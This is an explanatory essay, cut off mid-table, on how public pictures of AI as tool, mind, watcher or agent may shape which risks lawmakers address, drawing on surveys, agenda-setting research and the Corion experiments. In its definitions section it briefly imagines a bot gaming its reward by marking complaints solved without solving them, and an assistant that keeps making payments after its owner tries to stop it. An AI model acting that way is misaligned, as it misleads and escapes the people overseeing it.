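# How public mental models of AI shape which risks lawmakers prioritize

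## What is a mental model of AI, and how could it reach the law?

A mental model is a person's working picture of what something is, how it works and what it might do. People have mental models of furnaces, economies and diseases, and now of artificial intelligence (AI). Some think of AI as a tool, others as a watcher, a mind, or an agent that might stop obeying. These models may affect politics because lawmakers cannot deal with every possible harm at once, and they may legislate against the harms that voters find easiest to imagine.

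Jones, Ross and colleagues (2011), in *Mental models*, describe such models as internal representations that people build from experience, reason with, and use to filter new information. This filtering makes the models hard to change. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine will see a false answer as a bad result, while someone who thinks of it as a mind may see the same answer as a lie.

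Research on home thermostats shows how a mental model can guide behaviour. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents and found two theories of how the device works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off. In the valve theory, it works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes more heat flow. Engineers reject the valve theory, but Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held it. People who hold it turn the dial far up when they come home cold, expecting the house to warm faster. Automatic records from New Jersey townhouses showed behaviour that fit each theory. One household changed the setting around mealtimes and bedtime, which fits the feedback theory, while another changed it at least hourly whenever someone was awake, which fits the valve theory. Kempton had no interviews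 from those houses, so he could only guess which theory their residents held. People also don't always act on their model. One man who held the valve theory thought turning the dial far up was sinful, so he sometimes set it to the temperature he eventually wanted and put up with the cold, as someone who held the feedback theory would. Similarly, people may not demand the laws that their mental model of AI suggests.

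Perceived agency is the degree to which people think an AI system forms goals and acts on them by itself, whether or not it does. A user who complains that a chatbot "wanted" to keep the conversation going perceives more agency than one who complains that the company tuned it that way. Some of Kempton's informants talked about even a thermostat as if a little person inside it felt the cold and worked a switch. Language reinforces this belief. *Language of algorithms* (Kajava and Sawhney, 2023) draws on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between behaviour, which anyone can observe, and action, which requires an agent with a will. On that view, saying that a machine "performs actions" credits it with agency it lacks. STOA (2021), the European Parliament's science and technology foresight panel, warned that such language may lead people to blame the machine when something goes wrong and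 forget whoever delegated the task to it. Whom people blame plausibly affects whom they want a law to bind.

### Four kinds of harm

Privacy and surveillance risk is harm from using AI to collect, infer or expose information about people, or to watch them. An employer might run software over staff messages to guess who is pregnant or about to resign. Misuse is people using AI to do harm, as when a fraudster clones a grandson's voice and phones his grandmother for money. The two overlap when, for example, a stalker uses face recognition to identify a stranger. Any count of "privacy" fears against "misuse" fears therefore depends partly on how the researcher sorts such cases.

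Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company rewards a customer-service bot for closing complaints, and the bot learns to mark them as solved without solving them. That bot is misaligned, but its manager can still switch it off. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A small-scale example would be a software assistant that keeps making payments from its owner's bank account after the owner has tried every way of stopping it.

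The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes misalignment as making loss of control more likely. It names three conditions for the serious scenarios: systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

Definitions of "loss of control" over AI vary. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include a lapse that people later repair. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise*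 (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date"; read literally, it already covers a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. These differences make opinion polls harder to interpret, because two respondents who both fear "losing control of AI" may have quite different events in mind.

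### The chain from picture to law

The hypothesis is that people's picture of AI makes some harms easy to imagine, fear of those harms leads them to demand rules, and lawmakers notice the demand and pass laws in response.

A voter who pictures AI as a watcher might think of cameras and secret profiles, and ask a representative to limit data collection. The representative might then ask for a hearing on face recognition, which could lead to a privacy statute. A neighbour who pictures AI as an agent might worry instead about a system that resists being shut down, and want developers to prove that they can stop their own models. If that demand succeeded, the result would be a frontier AI law, which places safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The two statutes would bind different companies and require different things of them.

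Plenty can go wrong along the way, and much of it goes wrong in the legislature.

### Why attention is scarce

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes how agencies, interest groups, think tanks and citizens send members of Congress more material than they can use, of varying quality and on scores of subjects. Their main difficulty is deciding what to ignore. Committees help by working on many issues in parallel, but a final decision requires what Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, calls the "serial shift", the move from many issues at once to one at a time. Issues therefore compete for legislative attention, which is the share of speeches, hearings, bills and laws that lawmakers give to each issue. A warning that would lead to a hearing in a quiet year may be ignored when lawmakers are busy with other issues.

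Political attention need not track the size of a problem. Washington took up poverty in the early 1960s, while the poverty rate was falling fast. When the rate stagnated and then rose between 1978 and 1982, neither hearings nor budgets followed. Jones and Baumgartner attribute much of the change in any field to its "policy image", the way people outside a circle of specialists understand the subject. In the 1950s Americans saw nuclear power as progress, but by the 1960s they had begun to associate it with environmental danger, unsafe workplaces and the spread of weapons. This change came partly from new facts and partly from opponents' arguments. A policy image is close to a mental model that many people share, so the nuclear case is encouraging for the hypothesis about AI. But it is only one case, and the opponents of nuclear power were organised.

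The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how an issue gets onto the government's agenda in a 1984 book. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe its three streams in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. In the first, problems compete for attention. In the second, people inside and outside government develop solutions, often before anyone has asked for them. The third is politics, which consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. Occasionally a "policy window" opens and a policy entrepreneur, someone willing to spend time and money on the cause, joins a favoured solution to a current problem, but most windows close before anyone manages this.

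If Kingdon is right, public fear can shift the national mood but is not enough on its own, and a fear with a ready solution has an advantage over an equally strong fear without one. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's scheme to 63 documents on AI strategy that the US federal government issued between 2016 and 2020. Economic and geopolitical aims dominated. Among the ethical problems, privacy got substantial attention, while inequality and human rights got somewhat less. Schiff tentatively suggests that privacy benefited because it seemed to have technical fixes. In these documents, the government repeatedly called for public participation but mostly gave the actual work to experts from industry and government. The documents predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to Congress today, but they do show how a risk can gain priority with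 little help from public fear.

Critics of Kingdon's scheme have found, as DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge, that scholars use the same terms but define them differently. Almost any law, once passed, can therefore look like the result of someone using a policy window.

In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) asks why governments never adopt some policies that reach the agenda. In the United States, this is partly because a committee chair can schedule a hearing fairly easily, while a statute needs majorities in two chambers and usually the president's signature.

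### Concern and salience

Polls on AI often ask people how worried they are about a particular risk. This measures concern, which differs from salience, or how much the risk matters to people when nobody prompts them or when they weigh it against other issues. A voter can be very concerned about face recognition when a pollster brings it up but not think about it otherwise.

The usual gauge of salience in the United States is an open question that the Gallup organisation has asked for decades: what is the most important problem facing the country? Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, showed that the question mixes two things. One is the importance of an issue to a person, a weight *b*. The other is how far the issue is a problem, which Wlezien takes as the distance between what the person wants, *S*, and what the person is getting, *Q*. In its simplest form:

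important problem = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|

When a pollster asks for the most important problem, a voter names only the issue with the highest product of weight and distance from satisfaction. Suppose a voter gives the cost of living a weight of 0.4 and AI a weight of 0.1, and is 5 units from satisfaction on prices and 8 units on AI. The products are 2.0 and 0.8, so the voter names the cost of living, despite being unhappier about AI. If prices ease until the voter is only 1 unit from satisfaction on them, the product for the cost of living drops to 0.4 and AI becomes the voter's most important problem, although nothing about AI has changed.

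Real answers behave somewhat like this. Wlezien found that between 1973 and 2000, Americans named the economy more often when leading economic indicators worsened. By Jones and Baumgartner's count, the economy and national security together made up 83% of answers in 1983 and 20% in 2000, which left far more room for other issues. Rewording the question does not always help. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that answers about the most important "issue" were strikingly similar to answers about the most important "problem". But Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found that a new version of the question brought out more concern about global warming and the environment than the traditional one.

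For a mental model of AI to influence law, making a risk salient to voters is probably harder than making them concerned about it. High concern suggests that voters would approve of a rule if someone proposed it, but politicians have more to fear from neglecting a risk that voters are already thinking about.

### Analogies and existing law

A mental model of AI can also reach the law without a new statute, because judges and regulators have to fit new machines into existing legal categories and do so largely by analogy. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas develops this argument in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*.

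In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for what their users post. When a chatbot invents a defamatory claim, its maker may get some of that protection if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable if the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content. Likewise, a regulator who calls AI a "product" turns to product-safety law, which is poorly suited to dangers that arise during development and to violations of rights that do not resemble consumer harm.

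Maas collects 55 analogies for AI and notes which concerns each one brings forward. Describing AI as a tool of social control draws attention to surveillance and profiling, while describing it as a hacker's instrument draws attention to crime and terrorism. Calling it an "agent" raises concerns about whether it serves the person it works for and whether humans are gradually losing power. Calling it simply a "tool" leaves few concerns beyond reliability and engineering. The catalogue does not measure whether hearing "agent" changes how a lawmaker votes, and the one experiment Maas cites on policy preferences gives reason for caution. In that 2011 study, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned toward law-and-order responses, and people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to policies modelled on public health, but a majority in both groups still favored law and order.

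Such an analogy is one kind of issue frame, a way of describing an issue that stresses some of its features and so suggests some remedies. A frame is public and may differ from the speaker's private mental model. For example, a lobbyist may call AI a "tool" but think of it as something else.

### Other routes to the same law

Even if Congress passes a law on loss of control over AI in a year when voters fear loss of control, the voters may have had no influence on the law.

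Lawmakers also have their own mental models of AI, so a senator who pictures AI as an agent could write a shutdown bill without any pressure from constituents. Experts can supply both the warning and the draft text, as Schiff's strategy papers suggest they often do. Lobbyists may influence which problems lawmakers take up as well as how they address them. After the 2008 crisis, according to *The Power of Economic Interests*, the public worried about problems including foreclosures and unemployment, while Congress turned quickly to the deficit. The paper suggests that interest groups may have influenced that choice. It also notes that most earlier studies found lobbyists surprisingly weak, but those studies took the agenda as given and so would have missed any influence over it.

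News coverage and incidents are harder to separate from public opinion because they influence it. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. During the urban disorders of the late 1960s, public worry about crime, *New York Times* coverage and congressional hearings all rose together, though they had not moved together before. Hearings continued after the public and the newspapers lost interest, which Jones and Baumgartner attribute to law-enforcement professionals, victims' groups and Republican strategy. Anyone explaining why Congress turned to loss of control in 2026 has the same difficulty separating these influences.

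Politicians and companies may also shape the public's view of AI, and they have reasons to prefer some descriptions over others. Social media firms, for example, have long insisted that they are "technology companies" and not "media companies", a choice of words with legal consequences. A senator who warns of rogue machines may create fear that pollsters later interpret as public demand. Jones and Baumgartner found that public and congressional priorities rose and fell together in ten of sixteen policy fields, but not in science and technology. They acknowledge that this match cannot show whether Congress followed the public, the public followed Congress, or both reacted to the same events.

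### What evidence each link needs

| Link | Evidence that would support it | What could produce the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Picture to fear | Experiments that give random groups different descriptions of AI and then measure each fear separately | People who already fear AI choose the darker picture |
| Fear to demand for rules | Surveys that make people choose between specific rules, or accept a cost for them | Respondents approve of almost any rule a pollster names |
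| Demand to legislative attention | Salience that rises before hearings and bills do, in data that also track news, lobbying and incidents | One event alarms voters and lawmakers together |
| Attention to law | Records that follow bills from hearing to final text, with duties that fit the feared harm | Advocates attach an old solution to whatever problem is current |

Surveys provide much of the evidence in the upper half of the table. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, stress that survey results depend heavily on question wording, sample and timing. The vast majority of the about 1,800 AI questions in their database ask what people think. Few ask what people feel or do, although demand for a law partly consists of actions such as writing to a representative or changing a vote.

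The effects also multiply across the links. Suppose each link had a standardised effect of 0.5, so that a shift of one standard deviation in the cause moved the result by half of one. That would be a strong finding for any single link, but over four links the effect shrinks to 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, which would be hard to detect in any legislative record. This calculation assumes that lawmakers respond in proportion to what they hear, but Jones and Baumgartner's main finding is that they neglect issues for long periods and then respond in sudden bursts. A shift in how people picture AI could therefore have no visible effect for years and then a large one, in the same months when incidents, lobbyists and expert warnings are also most prominent.

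## How do people picture AI?

The four pictures of AI in the hypothesis suggest different dangers. The watcher suggests surveillance, and the agent suggests loss of control. A tool does what its user directs, so the danger is a careless or malicious user. A mind thinks and perhaps feels, so people may trust it too much or worry about how to treat it. People easily confuse the mind with the agent, but a chatbot could be a brilliant mind that acts only when asked a question, and a swarm of drones could pursue its targets without feeling anything.

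A poll that asked people to pick one of these four pictures would make everyone seem to hold exactly one. Several research teams have avoided this by letting people describe AI in their own words.

### What people compare AI to

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They recruited about a thousand people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, but lost four of those months to technical problems. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". The researchers removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, and kept 11,790.

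The researchers sorted these answers using software that turns each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program that groups answers with similar numbers. This produced 50 clusters containing about 80% of the answers. The researchers then merged clusters that seemed to share an idea. For example, they put answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef combining ingredients, and labeled the group "synthesizer". This left 20 "dominant metaphors", and they added each leftover answer to the nearest one if the two were similar enough. Another team might well have grouped the answers differently.

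The most common metaphors were a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Adding up related metaphors gives a rough map of the whole, with broader groups than the researchers' own:

| Related metaphors | Share of valid answers |
|---|---|
| Devices and stores of information: tool, search engine, computer, library, mirror, synthesizer | 39% |
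| People and minds: brain, assistant, child, teacher, friend | 27% |
| Things that move or grow by themselves: robot, lifeform, animal | 11% |
| Supernatural beings: genie, god, character from folklore | 6% |
| Future shaper, unexplored realm, thief | 7% |
| No dominant metaphor | 10% |

Answers that picture AI as a tool or a mind are easy to find in this table, but those that picture it as an agent are harder to find. Some robot answers mention the Terminator, while others describe a machine that only "tries to think". The animal answers include dogs learning tricks for rewards and a "tame wolf". Cheng and colleagues describe the lifeform as something that may grow beyond human control, but only 2% of answers fell into that group, and the examples they print are a flowering plant and a tree of knowledge.

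None of the 20 metaphors is a watcher or a spy, but Americans may still have worried about surveillance. The researchers asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", and a person who fears surveillance is probably thinking about how companies or governments use AI. One participant predicted that AI would mostly help rich companies commit more "data security violations". That answer was grouped under "future shaper", a category for things that will change the world for better and worse.

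Surveillance does come up when people talk about their concerns. In the open answers that *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes, privacy and surveillance came close behind job losses, often because the respondent had experienced something that felt intrusive. Perhaps people think that the company is watching them and that AI is the tool it uses. If so, someone can think of AI as a tool and still fear surveillance, and a count of metaphors will miss that fear.

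### Human-likeness, warmth and trust

Cheng and colleagues also scored how human each answer made AI sound. They had a language model estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in the sentence:

human-likeness = log [ *P*("he" or "she") / *P*("it") ]

In "AI is a teacher", a human pronoun fits better than "it", so the answer scores above zero and counts as human-like. The warmth score measures whether an answer's meaning is closer to a list of warm words or a list of cold ones, and the competence score works the same way. On average, every dominant metaphor except "thief" was warm. Even people who likened AI to an unexplored realm wrote about discovery rather than fear of the unknown.

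Over the period, the share of human-like answers rose by 34% in relative terms but remained a minority. Average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. More people likened AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. The researchers did not follow the same people from month to month, so the trend cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. The data also stop in August 2024, so they do not cover how people describe the more autonomous systems that have come into use since.

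Human-like wording is weak evidence that someone believes AI has a mind, because people can use such words casually. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed people in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*. The interviewees had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information, so they used words for what humans do, such as "thinking" and "reading".

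In this sample, people who made AI sound more human trusted it slightly more. Participants' age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI, together with the date, explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. Warmth and competence were much stronger predictors than human-likeness. Among the metaphors, "god" and "brain" were associated with higher trust and "thief" with much lower trust. Similarly, in two national US surveys of how people define AI, reported in *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025), people who trusted AI more defined it in more positive terms.

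These results don't fit well with the idea that people fear AI because it seems like a mind. Women and non-binary participants used more human-like metaphors than men did, but colder ones, and they trusted AI less. So the sort of person AI resembles may matter more than whether it resembles a person at all. But Cheng and colleagues adapted their trust questions from research on AI-generated content, and someone may trust a chatbot's recipes and still worry that nobody could shut down a more powerful system. It would also take an experiment, rather than a survey like this, to show whether the metaphors affect trust or the other way around.

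### How people think a chatbot produces an answer

A metaphor shows what AI reminds people of, which may be quite different from what they think happens inside it. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults on how AI works. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the poll data.

Most people (86%) knew that chatbots answer questions with text, but only 28% knew that they do so by guessing which words should come next from patterns they have learned. More people (45%) thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, which is partly true of chatbots that search the web, since they look some things up before writing. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users answered similarly, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% choosing the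 database. On how AI learns to write, 39% knew that it processes huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down the rules.

Like Kempton's valve theory of the thermostat, the database theory is wrong but works for most everyday purposes, and it leads to predictable mistakes, such as taking an invented answer for a stored fact. Only 51% knew that an AI "hallucination" is something the system has made up, and 21% thought the term meant that the AI was creating images in its mind.

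Two thirds of respondents chose an explanation in which the chatbot retrieves or recites something that already exists. That describes a tool with no goals of its own, which gives people little reason to fear losing control of it. People who picture AI this way might be more inclined to blame a harmful answer on whoever supplied the stored material, but the pollsters did not test that. They also did not offer an option saying that the chatbot thinks about the question. Some of the 45% who chose the database may have done so only because it sounded like the most sensible option.

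### How many people think AI can feel?

The most direct evidence on whether people see AI as a mind comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research group, began in 2021. In the first wave, 18% of Americans thought that sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pleasure or pain, already existed. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports 19% for 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 17% for November and December 2024, when 45% said no and 38% were unsure.

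After ChatGPT arrived, the metaphors in Cheng and colleagues' sample grew more human-like, but belief in sentient AI hardly changed. People apparently began to talk about AI as a friend or a teacher without concluding that it feels anything. People who are unsure whether AI is sentient are the most important group to track, because there are more than twice as many of them as believers and their views are less settled.

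Whether people believe something exists is also a poor guide to whether they want rules about it. In the latest wave, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, almost four times the share who thought it already existed. The AIMS question about sentience is about feeling, so someone who answers "no" may still think that AI pursues goals of its own.

In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues also tested how far researchers can rely on Prolific. They gave the same questionnaire to 1,099 people from a nationally representative sample and 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. Only 11% of the Prolific group believed that sentient AI already exists. That group also attributed less mind to AI and saw it as less of a threat. In the Prolific group, 64% had had a conversation with an AI or a robot, compared with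 29% of the nationally representative sample. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gap, so researchers could not remove it simply by adjusting for those factors.

This weakens the metaphor study, whose participants all came from Prolific. Cheng and colleagues' sample closely matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, but it could still differ in other ways. If Prolific users in 2023 were like those in 2024, a fully representative sample would probably have produced more metaphors of AI as a mind, and more of AI as a threat, than the table above shows.

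### Several pictures at once

One answer can combine several pictures of AI, but clustering puts each answer in one group, so the percentages make it look as if each person holds only one. A participant in *From tools to thieves* wrote that AI is "like if google pretended to be a human", which combines a search engine and a person. Another described a human brain without the emotions, and a third described a deity that makes decisions on a grand scale but has no empathy. This last answer was grouped under "god", though it is also close to an agent that feels nothing.

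The polls show the same pattern. In the Searchlight data, 66% of Americans thought that a chatbot retrieves or recites an answer. In the AIMS survey, 55% either believed that sentient AI exists or were not sure. These figures add up to 121%, so if both samples represent the same public, at least 21% of Americans hold the first view and do not rule out that some AI is sentient. The two views can be consistent, because AIMS asked about robots and AI in general. Someone may think of ChatGPT as a database but believe that a robot in a laboratory could have feelings.

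Setting seems to matter too. In *Welcome to the Brave New World*, workers who defined AI in the workplace stressed efficiency and automation, while members of the public who defined it in everyday life mentioned a wide range of familiar technologies. The two surveys had different respondents, so they cannot show that the same person pictures AI differently in the two settings, though some people probably do. The title of Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* summarizes a more recent survey, from July 2026. The same person can easily like AI as a tool and object to it being in charge.

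A lawmaker who wants to know what constituents think of "AI" will therefore get different answers depending on which kind of AI they picture. A question about chatbots will tend to make people picture a tool, and one about robots or military systems may make them picture an agent.

### The stories people already knew

Some of these pictures predate ChatGPT. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and first asked how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% mentioned computers doing something like human thinking, such as learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Thirty-six people gave no description, only a word or two such as "scary" or "creepy".

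The researchers then presented eight short stories about the future, four hopeful and four fearful, in random order. Respondents rated how likely each story was and whether it excited or concerned them on ten-point scales. The percentages for likelihood, concern and excitement are the shares of ratings that fell within the three points at the relevant end of the scale.

| Story | Had heard it | Likely | Concerned | Excited |
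|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers do more of our daily tasks | 53% | 48% | 13% | 29% |
| Machines replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 51% | 8% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 45% | 7% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 30% | 11% |
| We come to prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 18% | 51% | 8% |
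| AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 19% | 21% | 25% |
| Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 38% | 8% |

The percentages in the "likely" column add up to 222, so the average respondent thought that about two of the eight stories were likely. Respondents were already familiar with the idea of AI as an agent. Thirty per cent thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people, and only 16% thought it unlikely. But the wording is loose, and a respondent might have meant that computers would calculate faster or run more of the economy, without meaning that nobody could switch them off.

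The survey by Cave and colleagues also included no story about AI observing people, but for a different reason. They took their eight stories from a scheme of hopes and fears in Western, English-language narratives about intelligent machines. The survey is good evidence that the British public knew the story of an AI uprising, but it cannot show whether they knew that story better than one about surveillance.

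About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or politicians, and others thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Even if these people fear AI, they may not bother to demand anything from their representatives.

### Experts and everyone else

Lawmakers hear about AI from both experts and voters. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues compared the two groups in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), later published as a journal article, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). They surveyed about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios, which ranged from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI considers humans as a threat".

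On a scale from −100 to +100, the public gave the scenarios an average of 35 for risk and −5 for benefit, while the experts gave them 19 and 15. The experts also thought the scenarios were more likely to happen within ten years. Both groups judged the scenarios negatively overall, the experts only slightly (−4) and the public more strongly (−20).

The public also gave risk more weight than experts did. Brauner and colleagues estimated how each person's overall verdict on AI depended on that person's ratings of its risk and benefit. The weight on risk was −0.20 for experts and −0.36 for the public, and the weight on benefit was 0.62 for experts and 0.70 for the public. If two laypeople see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk 50 points higher, that person's verdict will be about 18 points lower. Between two experts, the same difference in risk lowers the verdict by about 10 points.

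The public and the experts broadly agreed on which scenarios were more likely than others, with a correlation of 0.73. But the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control and make people lonely. The experts thought it more likely that AI would improve health and favour certain groups of people. Laypeople leaned more toward seeing AI as a runaway agent, and experts toward seeing it as a useful tool with built-in biases. These comparisons do not show that most Germans expected to lose control of AI.

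Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that researchers found two clusters when they grouped the scenarios by their ratings. One contained supportive systems such as health monitors, and the other contained autonomous, dominant systems that make political decisions or determine warfare. Nobody had asked the respondents to separate tools from agents, so the clusters are better evidence for that distinction than answers to a direct question would have been. The watcher again had no cluster of its own.

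The team recruited its experts, all academics, through its own networks and public email addresses, so they do not represent engineers at leading AI companies. Petrova notes that the survey dates from early 2023, and expert opinion may have shifted considerably since. Interviews also suggest a narrower gap between experts and the public. In a 2024 study summarised by Brauner and colleagues, Jensen and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts. Both groups said that AI systems reflect their makers' values and biases, and both wanted human oversight where the stakes are high.

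Brauner and colleagues also found that laypeople who saw more risk in AI tended to see much less benefit in it (a correlation of −0.64), while the link was only about half as strong among experts (−0.30). When polled about AI risks, much of the public may be answering from one general feeling about AI, good or bad. If so, people who dislike AI will report high concern about surveillance, misuse and loss of control, however they picture AI.

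## Does seeing AI as an agent change what people fear and what rules they want?

If people answer questions about AI from one general feeling, a survey can show that those who see AI as an agent also fear it more, even if neither causes the other. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read either that an AI acts on its own or that it does not. The two groups should then start out with similar politics, experience and feelings about AI. If one group reports more fear after reading, either the description caused the difference or the groups differed by chance, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

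Psychologists often express such effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### An assistant called Corion

Stories about AI tend to confuse sentience with autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Sentience corresponds roughly to seeing AI as a mind, and autonomy to seeing it as an agent. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*.

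The researchers began with three pilot studies of 374 Americans in total. In the first, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each, and placed free will under both. In the third, 150 people tried out the descriptions the researchers planned to use.

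The four main experiments had 2,702 participants, all US adults from Prolific. The researchers preregistered each one, publicly recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, searches for information and summarises it. The autonomous version of Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, it switched itself on, dropped its calculations and read about wind and heat instead. The non-autonomous version stayed off until someone turned it on. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient version felt nothing.

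Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated Corion's capacities and said whether AI in general might harm people and whether they would support bans on advanced AI. Experiment 1 varied only Corion's autonomy, and experiment 2 only its sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both, so Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the reported test statistics.

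| Experiment | Quality described | Effect on perceived harm from AI | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomy | 0.28 | No clear effect |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentience | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomy | 0.24 | No clear effect |
| 3 | Sentience | No clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomy | 0.11 | No clear effect |
| 4 | Sentience | No clear effect | No clear effect |

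Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was small each time, about half a point on a seven-point scale in experiment 1. Sentience had this effect only in experiment 2, where the text didn't say whether Corion was autonomous. Participants seem to have assumed that a sentient Corion was also autonomous, since reading that it was sentient raised their ratings of its autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations. In experiment 1, reading that Corion was autonomous raised ratings of its sentience by 1.30 standard deviations. When the text specified both qualities, sentience still made Corion seem somewhat more autonomous, but it no longer made AI seem more harmful.

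Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience may frighten people because it makes them think of autonomy. Another explanation they offer is that experiment 3 took place after ChatGPT had changed news coverage of AI. If the first explanation is right, people fear sentient AI mainly because they expect it to act on its own.

Sentience had the larger average effect across all outcomes, at 0.90 standard deviations against 0.70 for autonomy. But these averages mostly reflect how much of a mind people saw in Corion, which matters less here than fear. Autonomy increased fear, but it also made people more inclined to say that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment.

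Autonomy did not clearly raise support for bans in any experiment, although people who saw more harm in AI supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. The experiments were too small to show whether fear leads people to want rules. In experiment 4, autonomy raised perceived harm by about 0.11 standard deviations, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.58. Even if that whole correlation were causal, support for bans would have risen by only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.11 × 0.58). Reliably detecting an effect that small would take more than 8,000 participants.

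The bans were also a poor match for the fear. One would have outlawed AI-enhanced humans, and another the development of sentient AI. Someone unsettled by an assistant that switches itself on might prefer a law requiring a working off switch, but the researchers did not include that option. The questions about harm were just as general, so a person who agreed that AI may harm future generations could have been thinking of surveillance, unemployment or extinction. The Corion experiments are therefore good evidence that perceived agency increases fear of AI, but not that it increases fear of loss of control in particular.

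### Changing the words but not the facts

Corion's readers learned different facts about what a machine could do. In public debate, people more often describe the same machine in different words, and the wording seems to matter less than the facts.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 470 Americans who had no special knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned participants to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes, about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The "machine" video explained how a model predicts the next word. The "tool" video showed how to use one for tasks such as summarising and brainstorming. The "companion" video presented models as social partners that could genuinely connect with people. Participants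 then rated, from one to seven, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

| Type of capacity | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

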